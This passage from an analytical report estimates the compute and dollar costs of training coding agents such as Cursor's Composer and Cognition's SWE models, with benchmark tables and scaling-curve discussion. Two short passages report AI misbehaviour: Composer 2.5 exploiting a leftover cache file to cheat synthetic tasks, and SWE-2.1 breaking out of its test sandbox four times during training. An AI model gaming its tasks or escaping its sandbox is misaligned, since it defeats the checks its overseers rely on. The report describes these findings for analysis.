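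Cursor didn't name the base model when it released its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026), a developer discovered within a day, from an identifier sent by Cursor's servers, that it was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor had access under a commercial agreement through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

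Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its parameters are divided into many groups and each token passes through only a few. It uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose and trained its base model. The team compared three open models on their knowledge of software libraries, their ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. It ignored agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which scored far higher on library knowledge (83.2% against 68.9%) and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

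The training had two phases. In the first, continued pretraining, the model learned to predict a large amount of additional text, mostly code. To check that this was worth paying for, the researchers trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model on different amounts of this text, then gave each the same RL. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards. The second phase was RL on simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers use. Cursor updated every parameter and spread the work over GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four.

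### Estimating Cursor's bill

Digital Applied (2026) quotes Lee Robinson of Cursor as saying that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute went into the base model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model did. Sanger, a Cursor founder, described it as "a 4x scale-up", which matches Robinson's figure if the 4x includes the base model's compute.

Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. The estimate goes as follows:

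1. Training the base took 6 × 32 billion active parameters × 30.5 trillion tokens ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Three times that, for Cursor's share, is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the work needs 12.3 million GPU-hours. That would occupy 10,000 H100s for 51 days.
4. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the bill is about $34 million.

It isn't certain that Robinson was counting K2's training as well as K2.5's. A chart that Cursor published with its next model, Composer 2.5, suggests that he was. As described in BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, it credits 7.5% of that model's compute to K2, 7.5% to K2.5 and 85% to Cursor. The equal shares fit the nearly equal numbers of tokens. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* also attributes the 85% figure to Cursor. The same calculation can then be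 repeated for Composer 2.5:

| Model | Base training counted | Cursor's FLOP | H100-hours at 40% of peak | Cost at 40% of peak | Cost at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | K2.5 only | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 million | $17 million | $33 million |
| Composer 2 | K2 and K2.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 12.3 million | $34 million | $68 million |
| Composer 2.5 | K2 and K2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 23.3 million | $64 million | $128 million |

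The last column is included because RL rarely keeps GPUs as busy as ordinary training does, since generating text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Cursor lowered its cost by using newer B300 processors and doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. It also trained Composer 2 before GPU rents reached their autumn level, and at the March contract price of $2.35 the $34 million becomes $29 million. If Cursor measured its shares in GPU-hours or dollars instead of FLOP, the result could be higher or lower.

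Synopticon Research estimated a similar $26 million to $35 million for Cursor's part of Composer 2, but the agreement is partly coincidental. It left out K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, which roughly halves the result, and used eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, which raises it by a third. The top of its range also assumes that Cursor added four times the base model's compute, which conflicts with Robinson's statement.

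Cursor probably started again from Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2.5, though it may have counted some of the work it had already done for Composer 2. The Composer 2 technical report describes continued pretraining with the AdamW optimizer, while Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes it with Muon.

All these figures cover only the final training run and leave out the virtual machines in which the agent practised. Cursor can run hundreds of thousands of these machines at once, but they probably add little to the cost. Ten million rollouts at the Tmax project's upper price of 2.5 cents each would cost $250,000, less than 1% of the $34 million. Staff also account for a smaller share of the cost than in academic projects. The technical report credits 54 people. Half a year of their time would cost $3.2 million at the $10,000 a month assumed earlier, or $16 million at five times that rate.

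Paying for the final training run of its free base model would have raised Cursor's compute bill by a third for Composer 2 and by about 18% for Composer 2.5. Cursor would also have had to pay for Moonshot's research and data, which may have been worth more than that compute. Still, at these proportions it makes sense for Cursor to build its own base, and it announced alongside Composer 2.5 that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

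### What the extra training achieved

Synopticon Research argues that Cursor got little for its money, because Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks in several programming languages. That comparison sets Moonshot's published score for K2.5 against Cursor's for Composer 2. With both models in Cursor's scaffold, the gain is much larger:

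| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's score | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold | Gain in the same scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 points |
| CursorBench | – | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 points |

Part of the gain in the last column comes from learning Cursor's tools, which helps Cursor's customers but not anyone using a different scaffold. CursorBench's tasks come from the company's own engineers and have short, vague requests. The median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for a typical task in SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Multilingual. CursorBench may be the better test of real work, but outsiders can't run it, and Cursor designed the training to match that kind of task.

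For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working project without breaking the rest, and Composer has to rebuild it. The project's existing tests check the result. Like SWE-smith's planted bugs, these tasks reuse a project that already runs. The tasks also gave Composer new ways to cheat. In one case, it used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like.

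Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training program inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probability of each possible next word. It then trains the model to give those probabilities at that step without the hint.

Savings on use can repay even a training bill this large. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites independent tests in which Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 per task and scored 63 on an index of coding agents, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14 and scored 67. Saving $3.70 per task would repay $64 million of training after about 17 million tasks, or around 17 for each of Cursor's more than one million daily users. This assumes that they would otherwise have used Opus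 at that setting and that the prices reflect what Cursor pays.

### Cognition, from 32 GPUs to thousands

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started much smaller. According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's research lead, a few interns worked on the company's first project with 32 H200 GPUs. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write fast GPU programs, a narrow task that a computer can score by checking each program's output and timing how long it runs. Even at H100 prices, 32 GPUs cost about $15,000 a week. The second project was an agent that only finds relevant files.

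By October 2025 the company was training a general coding model, SWE-1.5, on "thousands of GB200 NVL72 chips", according to a company statement quoted by Willison. These contain B200 processors, and a thousand of them would cost about $620,000 a week at the April 2026 price of $3.68 an hour each.

SWE-1.6, the successor to SWE-1.5, used the same base model and about a hundred times as much compute, as Baronio, Pan and colleagues report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (2026). Aigazine reports that the preview scored 51.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, compared with 40.1% for SWE-1.5. Cognition doesn't say how long the training took, but running two thousand GPUs for four weeks would have cost about $5 million.

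With a cluster this large, dividing it badly between generating rollouts and updating the model is expensive, because the faster side has to wait for the slower one. Baronio and colleagues set the time for the two jobs equal, which gives

training GPUs ÷ rollout GPUs = (1 + r) × rollout speed ÷ training speed

where r is the number of new tokens the model reads for each token it writes, and the speeds are in tokens per second per GPU, counting only written tokens for rollouts. If the model reads two tokens for each one it writes, and a GPU can write 1,000 tokens a second or train on 6,000, the ratio is 3 × 1,000 ÷ 6,000 = 0.5. A third of the GPUs should then do the training.

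Cognition next moved to Moonshot's large models. The scores below are from the company's own tests, and FrontierCode is its own benchmark:

| Agent | Released in 2026 | Base model | FrontierCode 1.1, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | July | Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% → 42.3% | 72.7% → 81.5% |
| SWE-2 | September | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 44.2% → 50.0% | 88.3% → 92.8% |
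| SWE-2 Flash | November | Inkling-Small, 276 billion parameters | 21.5% → 45.5% | 64.7% → 89.2% |

For SWE-1.7, Cognition collected rollouts from clusters in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Australia, because several small clusters were easier to rent at short notice than one big one. The distance matters little in RL because the remote clusters send back only text and rewards, and receive new parameters from time to time. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) presents the model's gains as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", since Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.7 extensively with RL.

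The gains from SWE-2 were smaller, at 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), and it stayed far behind the best closed models on the hardest command-line tasks. Cognition had tripled its number of environments since SWE-1.7. It also trained the model to work at several levels of effort in a single run, with the reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how much cost matters at each effort level. If λ is 0.2 per dollar, a successful attempt that costs 50 cents earns 0.9. At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode and cost 81% less to run.

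Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that the company started from an American base model and first trained it on a few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so three trillion tokens would take 6 × 12 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $415,000 on H100s at 40% of peak. This estimate excludes the RL that followed. SWE-2 Flash matched SWE-2, which has ten times as many parameters, on the newer FrontierCode 2.0. However, its base model was weak at long command-line tasks. SWE-2 Flash scored 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a free Chinese model of similar size, scored 41.8% without any work by Cognition.

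The latest version, SWE-2.1, came out on 24 November 2026. It scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from SWE-2's 24.1%, and 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 24.2%. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes the improvement to more varied tasks and to stable rollout lengths, which allowed "many days of training". The company also had to pay for tighter security, because it was training the model to find and exploit software flaws. It built a test in which the model tries to break out of its sandbox. Even after engineers had searched the sandbox for weaknesses, the model found a new way out four times during training, and an alarm alerted the researchers each time.

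### How soon a better base model arrives

Moonshot keeps improving its models, so its next free version may soon catch up with one that another company has retrained. Kimi K3 appeared within weeks of SWE-1.7 and beat it on both benchmarks in the table above. Kimi K3.1 scores 59.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, almost ten points more than SWE-2.1, but SWE-2.1 scores more than twice as high as Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode 2.0.

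Composer 2.5 has also fallen behind a newer open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on some tests. In Cognition's tests from July, it scored 25.6% on FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, and was slightly behind on SWE-bench Multilingual too. The comparison may be unfair, because Cognition competes with Cursor and its figure for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 71.6%, is eight points lower than Cursor's. Still, Composer 2.5 cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and on some kinds of work its lead over free models lasted at most a few months. The companies' gains seem to last longest on work that resembles their own products, which Moonshot has less reason to train for.

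### Training for office work

Paper Instruments built its office agent, Ultramarine 1 Flash, on a much smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. That model has 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active, so each token takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as with Kimi K3. The company hasn't disclosed how much it spent on RL.

Paper Instruments had the most difficulty with the tasks, because no one can check a legal memo by running it, as they can with code. The company considered three sources of tasks. Records of real use were too ambiguous to grade. For example, a user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies might mean the top ten by revenue or by market value, and a grader based on what that user meant would penalise good answers to the other reading. Tasks written by experts avoid this problem, but they are expensive and hard to produce in large numbers.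 The company therefore had models generate all the tasks and grading criteria.

The wording of each criterion needed care. In one example, a board has to decide on a financial forecast. Requiring the phrase "sole forecast basis" is too strict because correct answers can use other words, and requiring "a useful forecast update" is too loose because an answer can leave out half the decision and still pass. The criterion that worked lists the two things the board can approve immediately and the two that lawyers must clear first.

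### Why size raises the minimum, and what LoRA changes

The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token needs, but the GPUs have to hold all the parameters in memory. Kimi K2.5 needs about as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-32B, the model behind DeepSWE and SERA. In the 16-bit format common in training, Qwen3-32B takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte H100. Kimi K2.5 takes up 2.1 terabytes, enough to fill 26 H100s, and Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill 70.

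Training needs far more memory than that. Feng and Bertoncini of the company Applied Compute describe, in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (2026), what full fine-tuning has to store for each parameter. The table compares this with LoRA, assuming that LoRA adds 2.8 billion parameters, 0.1% of the model:

| What has to be stored | Bytes per trained parameter | Kimi K3, full fine-tuning | Kimi K3, LoRA |
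|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the whole model, on the GPUs | 2 | 5.6 TB | 5.6 TB |
| More precise copy of the trained parameters | 4 | 11.2 TB | 11 GB |
| Two running averages that guide the updates | 4 | 11.2 TB | 11 GB |
| Space for incoming changes | 4 | 11.2 TB | 11 GB |
| A saved checkpoint | 10 | 28 TB | 28 GB |

Feng and Bertoncini kept the data in the middle three rows in the machines' ordinary memory. They sent changes over in small pieces, which nearly eliminated the space needed to receive them. They also stopped storing intermediate results that they could quickly recalculate, which freed about 90 of the 270 gigabytes on each B300 GPU. Together these steps cut the number of GPUs needed for one training copy of the model by about 40%. Saving a checkpoint would have taken 75 to 90 minutes, so they rewrote the code that does it and made it two to four times as fast.

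The model also has to produce rollouts, which takes four B300 machines for Kimi K3 in 16-bit form. With most of the model compressed to 4 bits, it fits on one machine and runs well on two, and it matched the trainer about as closely as the 16-bit version did. Each new base model also brings its own bugs. Kimi K3 combines two sets of parameters into one when it loads, and the rollout software kept using the old combination after each update. This silently corrupted the rollouts until the team noticed.

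So the smallest possible run on Kimi K3 needs dozens of GPUs, even if it lasts only a day. A hundred B200s would cost about $23,000 a day at the November price of $9.52 an hour each. Repeating DeepSWE's 200 training steps with Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would take 3.25 times as much arithmetic and cost about $82,000 if the GPUs ran equally efficiently. Feng and Bertoncini completed 50 steps on a long coding task within a day, and matched the result that a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. Cursor spent tens of millions of dollars because it trained for so long, and a team with a narrower aim could stop much earlier.

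LoRA lowers this minimum more than it lowers the total cost. It removes nearly all the memory in the middle rows of the table, but the GPUs still have to hold the whole base model, and the rollouts cost as much as before. LoRA saves up to a third of the arithmetic in the updates. In the Tmax run, two of eight machines ran the updates, so LoRA would have saved up to about 8% of the GPU bill. LoRA is also a poor fit for continued pretraining like Cursor's, since a small set of added parameters probably can't absorb that much new material.

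The larger benefit is that customers can share a model. A hosted training service can keep one copy of a trillion-parameter model in memory and attach a different set of LoRA parameters for each customer, so an individual can afford a small experiment on a model too large to load on their own hardware.

### The base models were already agents

All of these companies started with models that could already use tools. Kimi K2.5 solved 65.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's scaffold before Cursor trained it, and Moonshot had put both Kimi K2.7 and Kimi K3 through extensive RL before Cognition received them. Even Inkling-Small, the weakest of the base models, solved 64.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Cursor and Cognition paid to make working agents better, cheaper to run and more suited to their own products. Someone who only wants a capable coding agent can download Kimi K3, which scores 88.3%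 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without further training, and pay only for the machines to run it.

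## How fast cost rises with performance, and how fast prices fall

Most of the prices collected so far come from projects that used different base models, tests and accounting, so comparing them reveals little about what a better score costs. One set of experiments varied only the amount spent. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on between 400 and 16,000 SERA trajectories, keeping the teacher model, scaffold and context length the same, and averaged three runs at each size:

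| Trajectories | Cost | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Standard deviation between runs | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.4% | – | – |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% | 0.8 | $8 |
| 750 | $140 | 36.4% | 1.3 | $22 |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% | 1.2 | $57 |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% | 1.6 | $350 |
| 4,200 | $784 | 41.8% | 3.6 | $105 |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% | 1.2 | $272 |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% | 0.7 | $617 |

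Between the smallest and largest data sets, spending doubled a little more than five times and the score rose by 13 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling. At that rate, each extra point raises the total cost by about a third, and ten points multiply it by about 17. The cost of one more point rose from $22 to about $600. The jump to $350 in the middle is probably noise, because the three runs with 4,200 trajectories scored from 39.0% to 45.8%.

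The first $75 of spending produced far more improvement per dollar than any later spending. It accounted for nine of the 22 points gained with the full $2,987, probably because a few hundred examples are enough to teach the model how to use the scaffold and navigate a project.

These costs cover one attempt per trajectory, although SERA's method usually needs two. Counting both would multiply every cost by about 1.7 but would not change the gain per doubling.

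### Where SERA's curve leads

Shen and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

y = c − a·x^(−b)

Here y is the score and x is the cost in thousands of dollars. As x grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so c is the ceiling that the score approaches but never reaches. The number a is the score's distance below the ceiling at a cost of $1,000, and b determines how fast the distance shrinks as the cost rises.

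Shen and colleagues put the ceiling at about 70%. With that value, the seven results give an a of about 27.1 and a b of about 0.116. Because b is so small, halving the distance to the ceiling requires spending almost 400 times as much. The formula puts the price of 60% at about $5 million and the price of 65% at about $2 billion, so the ceiling has no practical meaning. It is also implausible for a student that learns by imitation, because the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, scored only 50.5% at the same context length. Shen and colleagues call the extrapolation uncertain.

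Even short extrapolations from this curve are shaky. The paper predicts the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, which scored 50.0%, in three places:

| Part of the paper | Teacher | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | not stated | $9,000 |
| Appendix on the formula | GLM-4.5-Air, bought from z.ai | $7,000 |
| Appendix on the formula | GLM-4.5-Air, on rented GPUs | $15,000 |
| Appendix on costs | GLM-4.6, bought from z.ai | $6,000 |
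| Appendix on costs | GLM-4.5-Air, bought from z.ai | $23,000 |
| Appendix on costs | GLM-4.5-Air, on rented GPUs | $47,000 |

The choice of teacher explains some of the range, but the two appendices differ by a factor of three even for the same teacher and the same way of running it. The seven results are compatible with either figure. Three different curves fit them about equally well:

| Shape of the curve | Average error on the seven results | Cost of reaching 50% |
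|---|---|---|
| Same gain from every doubling, no ceiling | 0.4 points | $8,400 |
| Ceiling at 70% | 0.5 points | $14,000 |
| Ceiling at 55% | 0.5 points | about $50,000 |

The target is uncertain too. Devstral-Small-2's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the ceiling is 70%, lowering or raising the target by that much changes the predicted cost to $8,000 or $25,000. A curve like this is good for estimating scores at prices between those tested, but for a budget several times larger than any the team tried, it gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

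### More data and better data

*Skywork-SWE* found the same pattern with a different base model and different data. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of trajectories doubled, and it was still rising at 8,209, the largest number tested. Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score from 6.4% to 38.0%.

The final training run used eight H800 GPUs for 12 hours, which would cost about $190 at $2 per GPU-hour. The trajectories must have cost far more, because the team kept only successful attempts, and its teacher models' success rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates and the number of successes from each teacher imply about 70,000 attempts, which would cost $35,000 at the 50 cents per attempt that CoderForge paid. Another doubling of the trajectories would cost at least that much again and require new tasks,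 since the team had already used all 10,169 of its own.

The usefulness of trajectories depends on which tasks they cover, not just on how many there are. Shen and colleagues compared four mixtures of Django data and general data, testing each on Django issues. The student caught up with its teacher after about 8,000 trajectories when trained on Django data alone, but was still behind after 16,000 when trained on general data alone. The difference was already statistically clear at 1,500 trajectories, which would cost $280. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, extra attempts at the same tasks eventually stopped helping, but adding new tasks still improved results.

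### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

The best study of how RL improves with spending is about reasoning models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200 machines, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They found that the share of new problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

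R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one comparison, their best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, the model makes 20% of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Each doubling of compute brings a large gain at first, but further doublings soon bring almost nothing. SERA's curve does not flatten as abruptly in the range tested.

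The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $368,000 at the April 2026 price for a B200 and $952,000 at the November price. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it predicted the second half closely. However, this forecast covers only a single doubling of GPU-hours, and a team has to pay for half of the run before it can make one.

Small teams can't make much use of the method. Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fit unstable. That is about 3,450 H100-hours, since a B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H100. The whole Tmax-9B run took less than that and SkyRL-Agent's took 4,601, so most academic runs would end before or soon after the fitting could begin.

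Different recipes have different ceilings, and the one that does best in a short trial may not have the highest. Small batches of problems gave better results early in training but levelled off lower than large ones. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised its ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers, which also helped stabilise Tmax, raised one early recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Most of the researchers' other changes affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling more than the ceiling itself.

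Model size mattered more than any of this. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Someone who can download both models for free can therefore save more money by choosing a better starting model than by improving the training method.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in computing improves performance by the same amount. Both fit the paper's training runs almost perfectly, because performance usually levels off only after more training than most teams can afford. Both also gave reliable forecasts for maths up to twice the computing used for the fit. Forecasts for coding and planning were worse because scores fluctuated more during training.

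No one has established either curve for agents that work over many turns, and Khatri and colleagues leave that to future research. The closest example is the long training run of DR Tulu, a research agent. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, each extra point cost about $6,000 between 6,000 and 9,700 GPU-hours and about $30,000 after that.

### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI progress, thinks RL is a very expensive way to improve a model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. One shows the model's score on AIME, a school maths competition, rising with the amount of RL training. The other shows it rising with the amount of computing per answer. Both charts seem to cover a hundredfold increase in computing. More computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL training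 raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

RL's line is therefore about half as steep. Each step along the axis multiplies the amount of computing, so the same gain takes twice as many steps with RL. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL, compared with 100 times as much computing per answer. That is about 4.5 points per doubling of RL and 9 per doubling of computing per answer. A later OpenAI chart fits the RL estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL across o1 and o3.

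Ord argues that RL seemed cheap only because companies started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as creating the original model, using ten times as much RL raises the total cost by 9%. Once RL costs as much as creating the model, using ten times as much makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Writing in October 2025, he expected leading companies to reach that point soon.

One reader of the essay's forum copy, *how well does rl scale*, objected that extra computing per answer can't replace RL, because every model eventually stops improving as its reasoning gets longer, and RL raises the level at which it stops. Ord agreed that RL lets a model make good use of longer reasoning, but said that most of RL's benefit comes that way, so the developer pays for the training and the user then pays for longer answers every time. The reader replied that this is no obstacle if the longer answers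 complete more valuable tasks, because customers will pay more for those. Ord doubted that ordinary consumers would pay a hundred times as much, but he thought some industrial users might.

Another reader pointed out that the small amount of information RL gets from each rollout, which Ord had linked to its shallow slope, doesn't explain the slope by itself. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than ordinary training, its curve would move sideways on the chart and keep the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as training goes on. This may well happen with a fixed set of tasks, since a model learns little from tasks it almost always solves. Supplying harder tasks would help, but would also cost money.

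Results from coding agents fit part of Ord's argument. *Skywork-SWE* raised its agent's score from 38.0% to 47.0% by making eight attempts at each issue and having another model choose the best. That is three points per doubling of computing, slightly more than SERA's 2.5 points per doubling of training. DeepSWE gained roughly five points per doubling with eight attempts.

Unlike the companies Ord had in mind, anyone who starts from a free model has no large earlier training bill, so ten times as much RL means roughly ten times the total bill from the beginning. But that bill starts in the thousands of dollars. Cursor's own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the base model's training had, well past the point that Ord described as expensive.

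### From $75 to $25 million

The ladder below runs from the cheapest SERA model to a commercial one. It prices GPUs at $2 an hour to match SERA's figures, which reduces the earlier estimate for Composer 2 from $34 million to $25 million:

| Agent | Base model | What the price covers | Price | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, 400 trajectories | Qwen3-32B | data and training | $75 | 33.5% |
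| SERA, 16,000 trajectories | Qwen3-32B | data and training | $2,987 | 46.6% |
| SERA, best model | Qwen3-32B | data (both attempts) and training | $7,160 | 49.5% |
| SkyRL-Agent | Qwen3-32B | GPUs for the final RL run | $9,202 | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | GPUs for the final RL run | $18,360 | 42.2% |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | data and training (rough estimate) | $35,000 | 38.0% |
| CoderForge | Qwen3-32B | data and training | about $140,000 | 59.4% |
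| OpenSWE | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | environments, data and training | about $1.5 million | 62.4% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | GPUs for the final run | about $25 million | 73.7% (on SWE-bench Multilingual) |

Between $75 and $1.5 million, the cost rises by a factor of 20,000 and the score rises by 29 points, or about two points per doubling of cost. This is close to the slope of SERA's curve, but partly by coincidence, since SkyRL-Agent, DeepSWE and Skywork-SWE all cost more than SERA's best model and scored lower.

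The scaffold alone can change a model's score substantially. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model has a published score of 40.2% with the SWE-agent scaffold. *Skywork-SWE* tested the same model with another scaffold, OpenHands, and reported about 31%. On SERA's cost curve, a team would have to spend about 12 times as much to gain those nine points.

Context length also distorts the comparison, because CoderForge trained its model on much longer texts than SERA did. The prices cover different things, and only OpenSWE's includes the cost of building environments. Some of the base models may have been trained on more of the benchmark's answers than others.

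Composer 2 is the hardest to compare with the others because Cursor started with such a strong model. Cursor paid about $2.9 million per point gained on SWE-bench Multilingual, but about $1 million per point on its own CursorBench.

### The choice of benchmark

The benchmark can decide whether a retrained open model seems to have caught up with the best closed ones. Cognition tested SWE-2, its retrained version of Kimi K3, against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. One of the benchmarks, DeepSWE 1.1, has nothing to do with the agent of the same name:

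| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Share of Kimi K3's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 38% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% | 14% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% | 7% |

SWE-2 leads both closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but scores less than half as much as either on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's training added between four and six points on every benchmark, which was enough to turn a deficit into a lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but closed only a sixth of the gap to Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, scored 81.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.

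A simple model explains how a small difference in reliability can produce such a large difference in scores. Suppose that an agent fails a task if it makes a single bad mistake, and that each step carries the same independent risk:

| Chance of a bad mistake per step | Success on 50-step tasks | Success on 500-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 88% | 29% |
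| 0.125% | 94% | 54% |

Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% adds 17 points on the short tasks and only seven on the long ones. Halving it from 0.25% to 0.125% adds six points on the short tasks and 25 on the long ones. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes. But a developer who measures progress on short tasks may conclude that further training is hardly worth the money just as it starts to produce large gains on long ones.

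The gap on long tasks soon narrowed. SWE-2.1 and the free Kimi K3.1 both at least doubled SWE-2's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

When a model is trained for one kind of work, the cost per point can also vary widely between benchmarks. Based on the OpenThoughts-Agent comparison, SERA's cost per point was about nine times as high on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as on SWE-bench Verified.

### How the price of 42% fell

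In July 2025, DeepSWE brought Qwen3-32B to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified with $18,360 of GPU time, at $2 an hour. In January 2026, Shen and colleagues brought the same base model to 44.0% for $1,382. The price of this level of performance had fallen by a factor of 13 in six months. When the trajectories came from z.ai instead of rented GPUs, the cost was $679.

The cost then fell again because the trajectories were published. A team that downloads them pays only for training, at 5.6 cents per trajectory, so reproducing the 44.0% model costs about $410.

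This fall in price is a poor basis for projecting a trend, because most of it comes from switching from RL to imitation. Imitation was already fairly cheap in the first half of 2025, when SWE-smith came out. Shen and colleagues put the cost of SWE-smith's data and training at $3,395. The size of the fall since then depends on which score is used for SWE-smith's method. If it is the published 40.2%, SERA matches it for $560 to $784, a four- to sixfold fall.

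Shen and colleagues instead measured 32.6% when they repeated the method at a shorter context length. They claim that SERA reaches that score for $60, a 57-fold saving, but they spent more than $60 on every model they tested. The comparison also uses different base models, since the SWE-smith version started from Qwen2.5 and SERA started from Qwen3, which scored 24.4% before any training.

Even in 2025, a user who only wanted an agent at this level didn't have to pay to train one. *Skywork-SWE*, published that June, lists a score of 46.8% for Devstral, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, which is higher than DeepSWE's score a month later. By 2026, even the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B beat DeepSWE without further training. The $18,360 and the $1,382 are prices for training a particular model to act as an agent. They matter to someone who needs that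 model, or if developers stop publishing models that are already agents.

### What made it cheaper

Several changes lowered the price of a given score, and one raised it:

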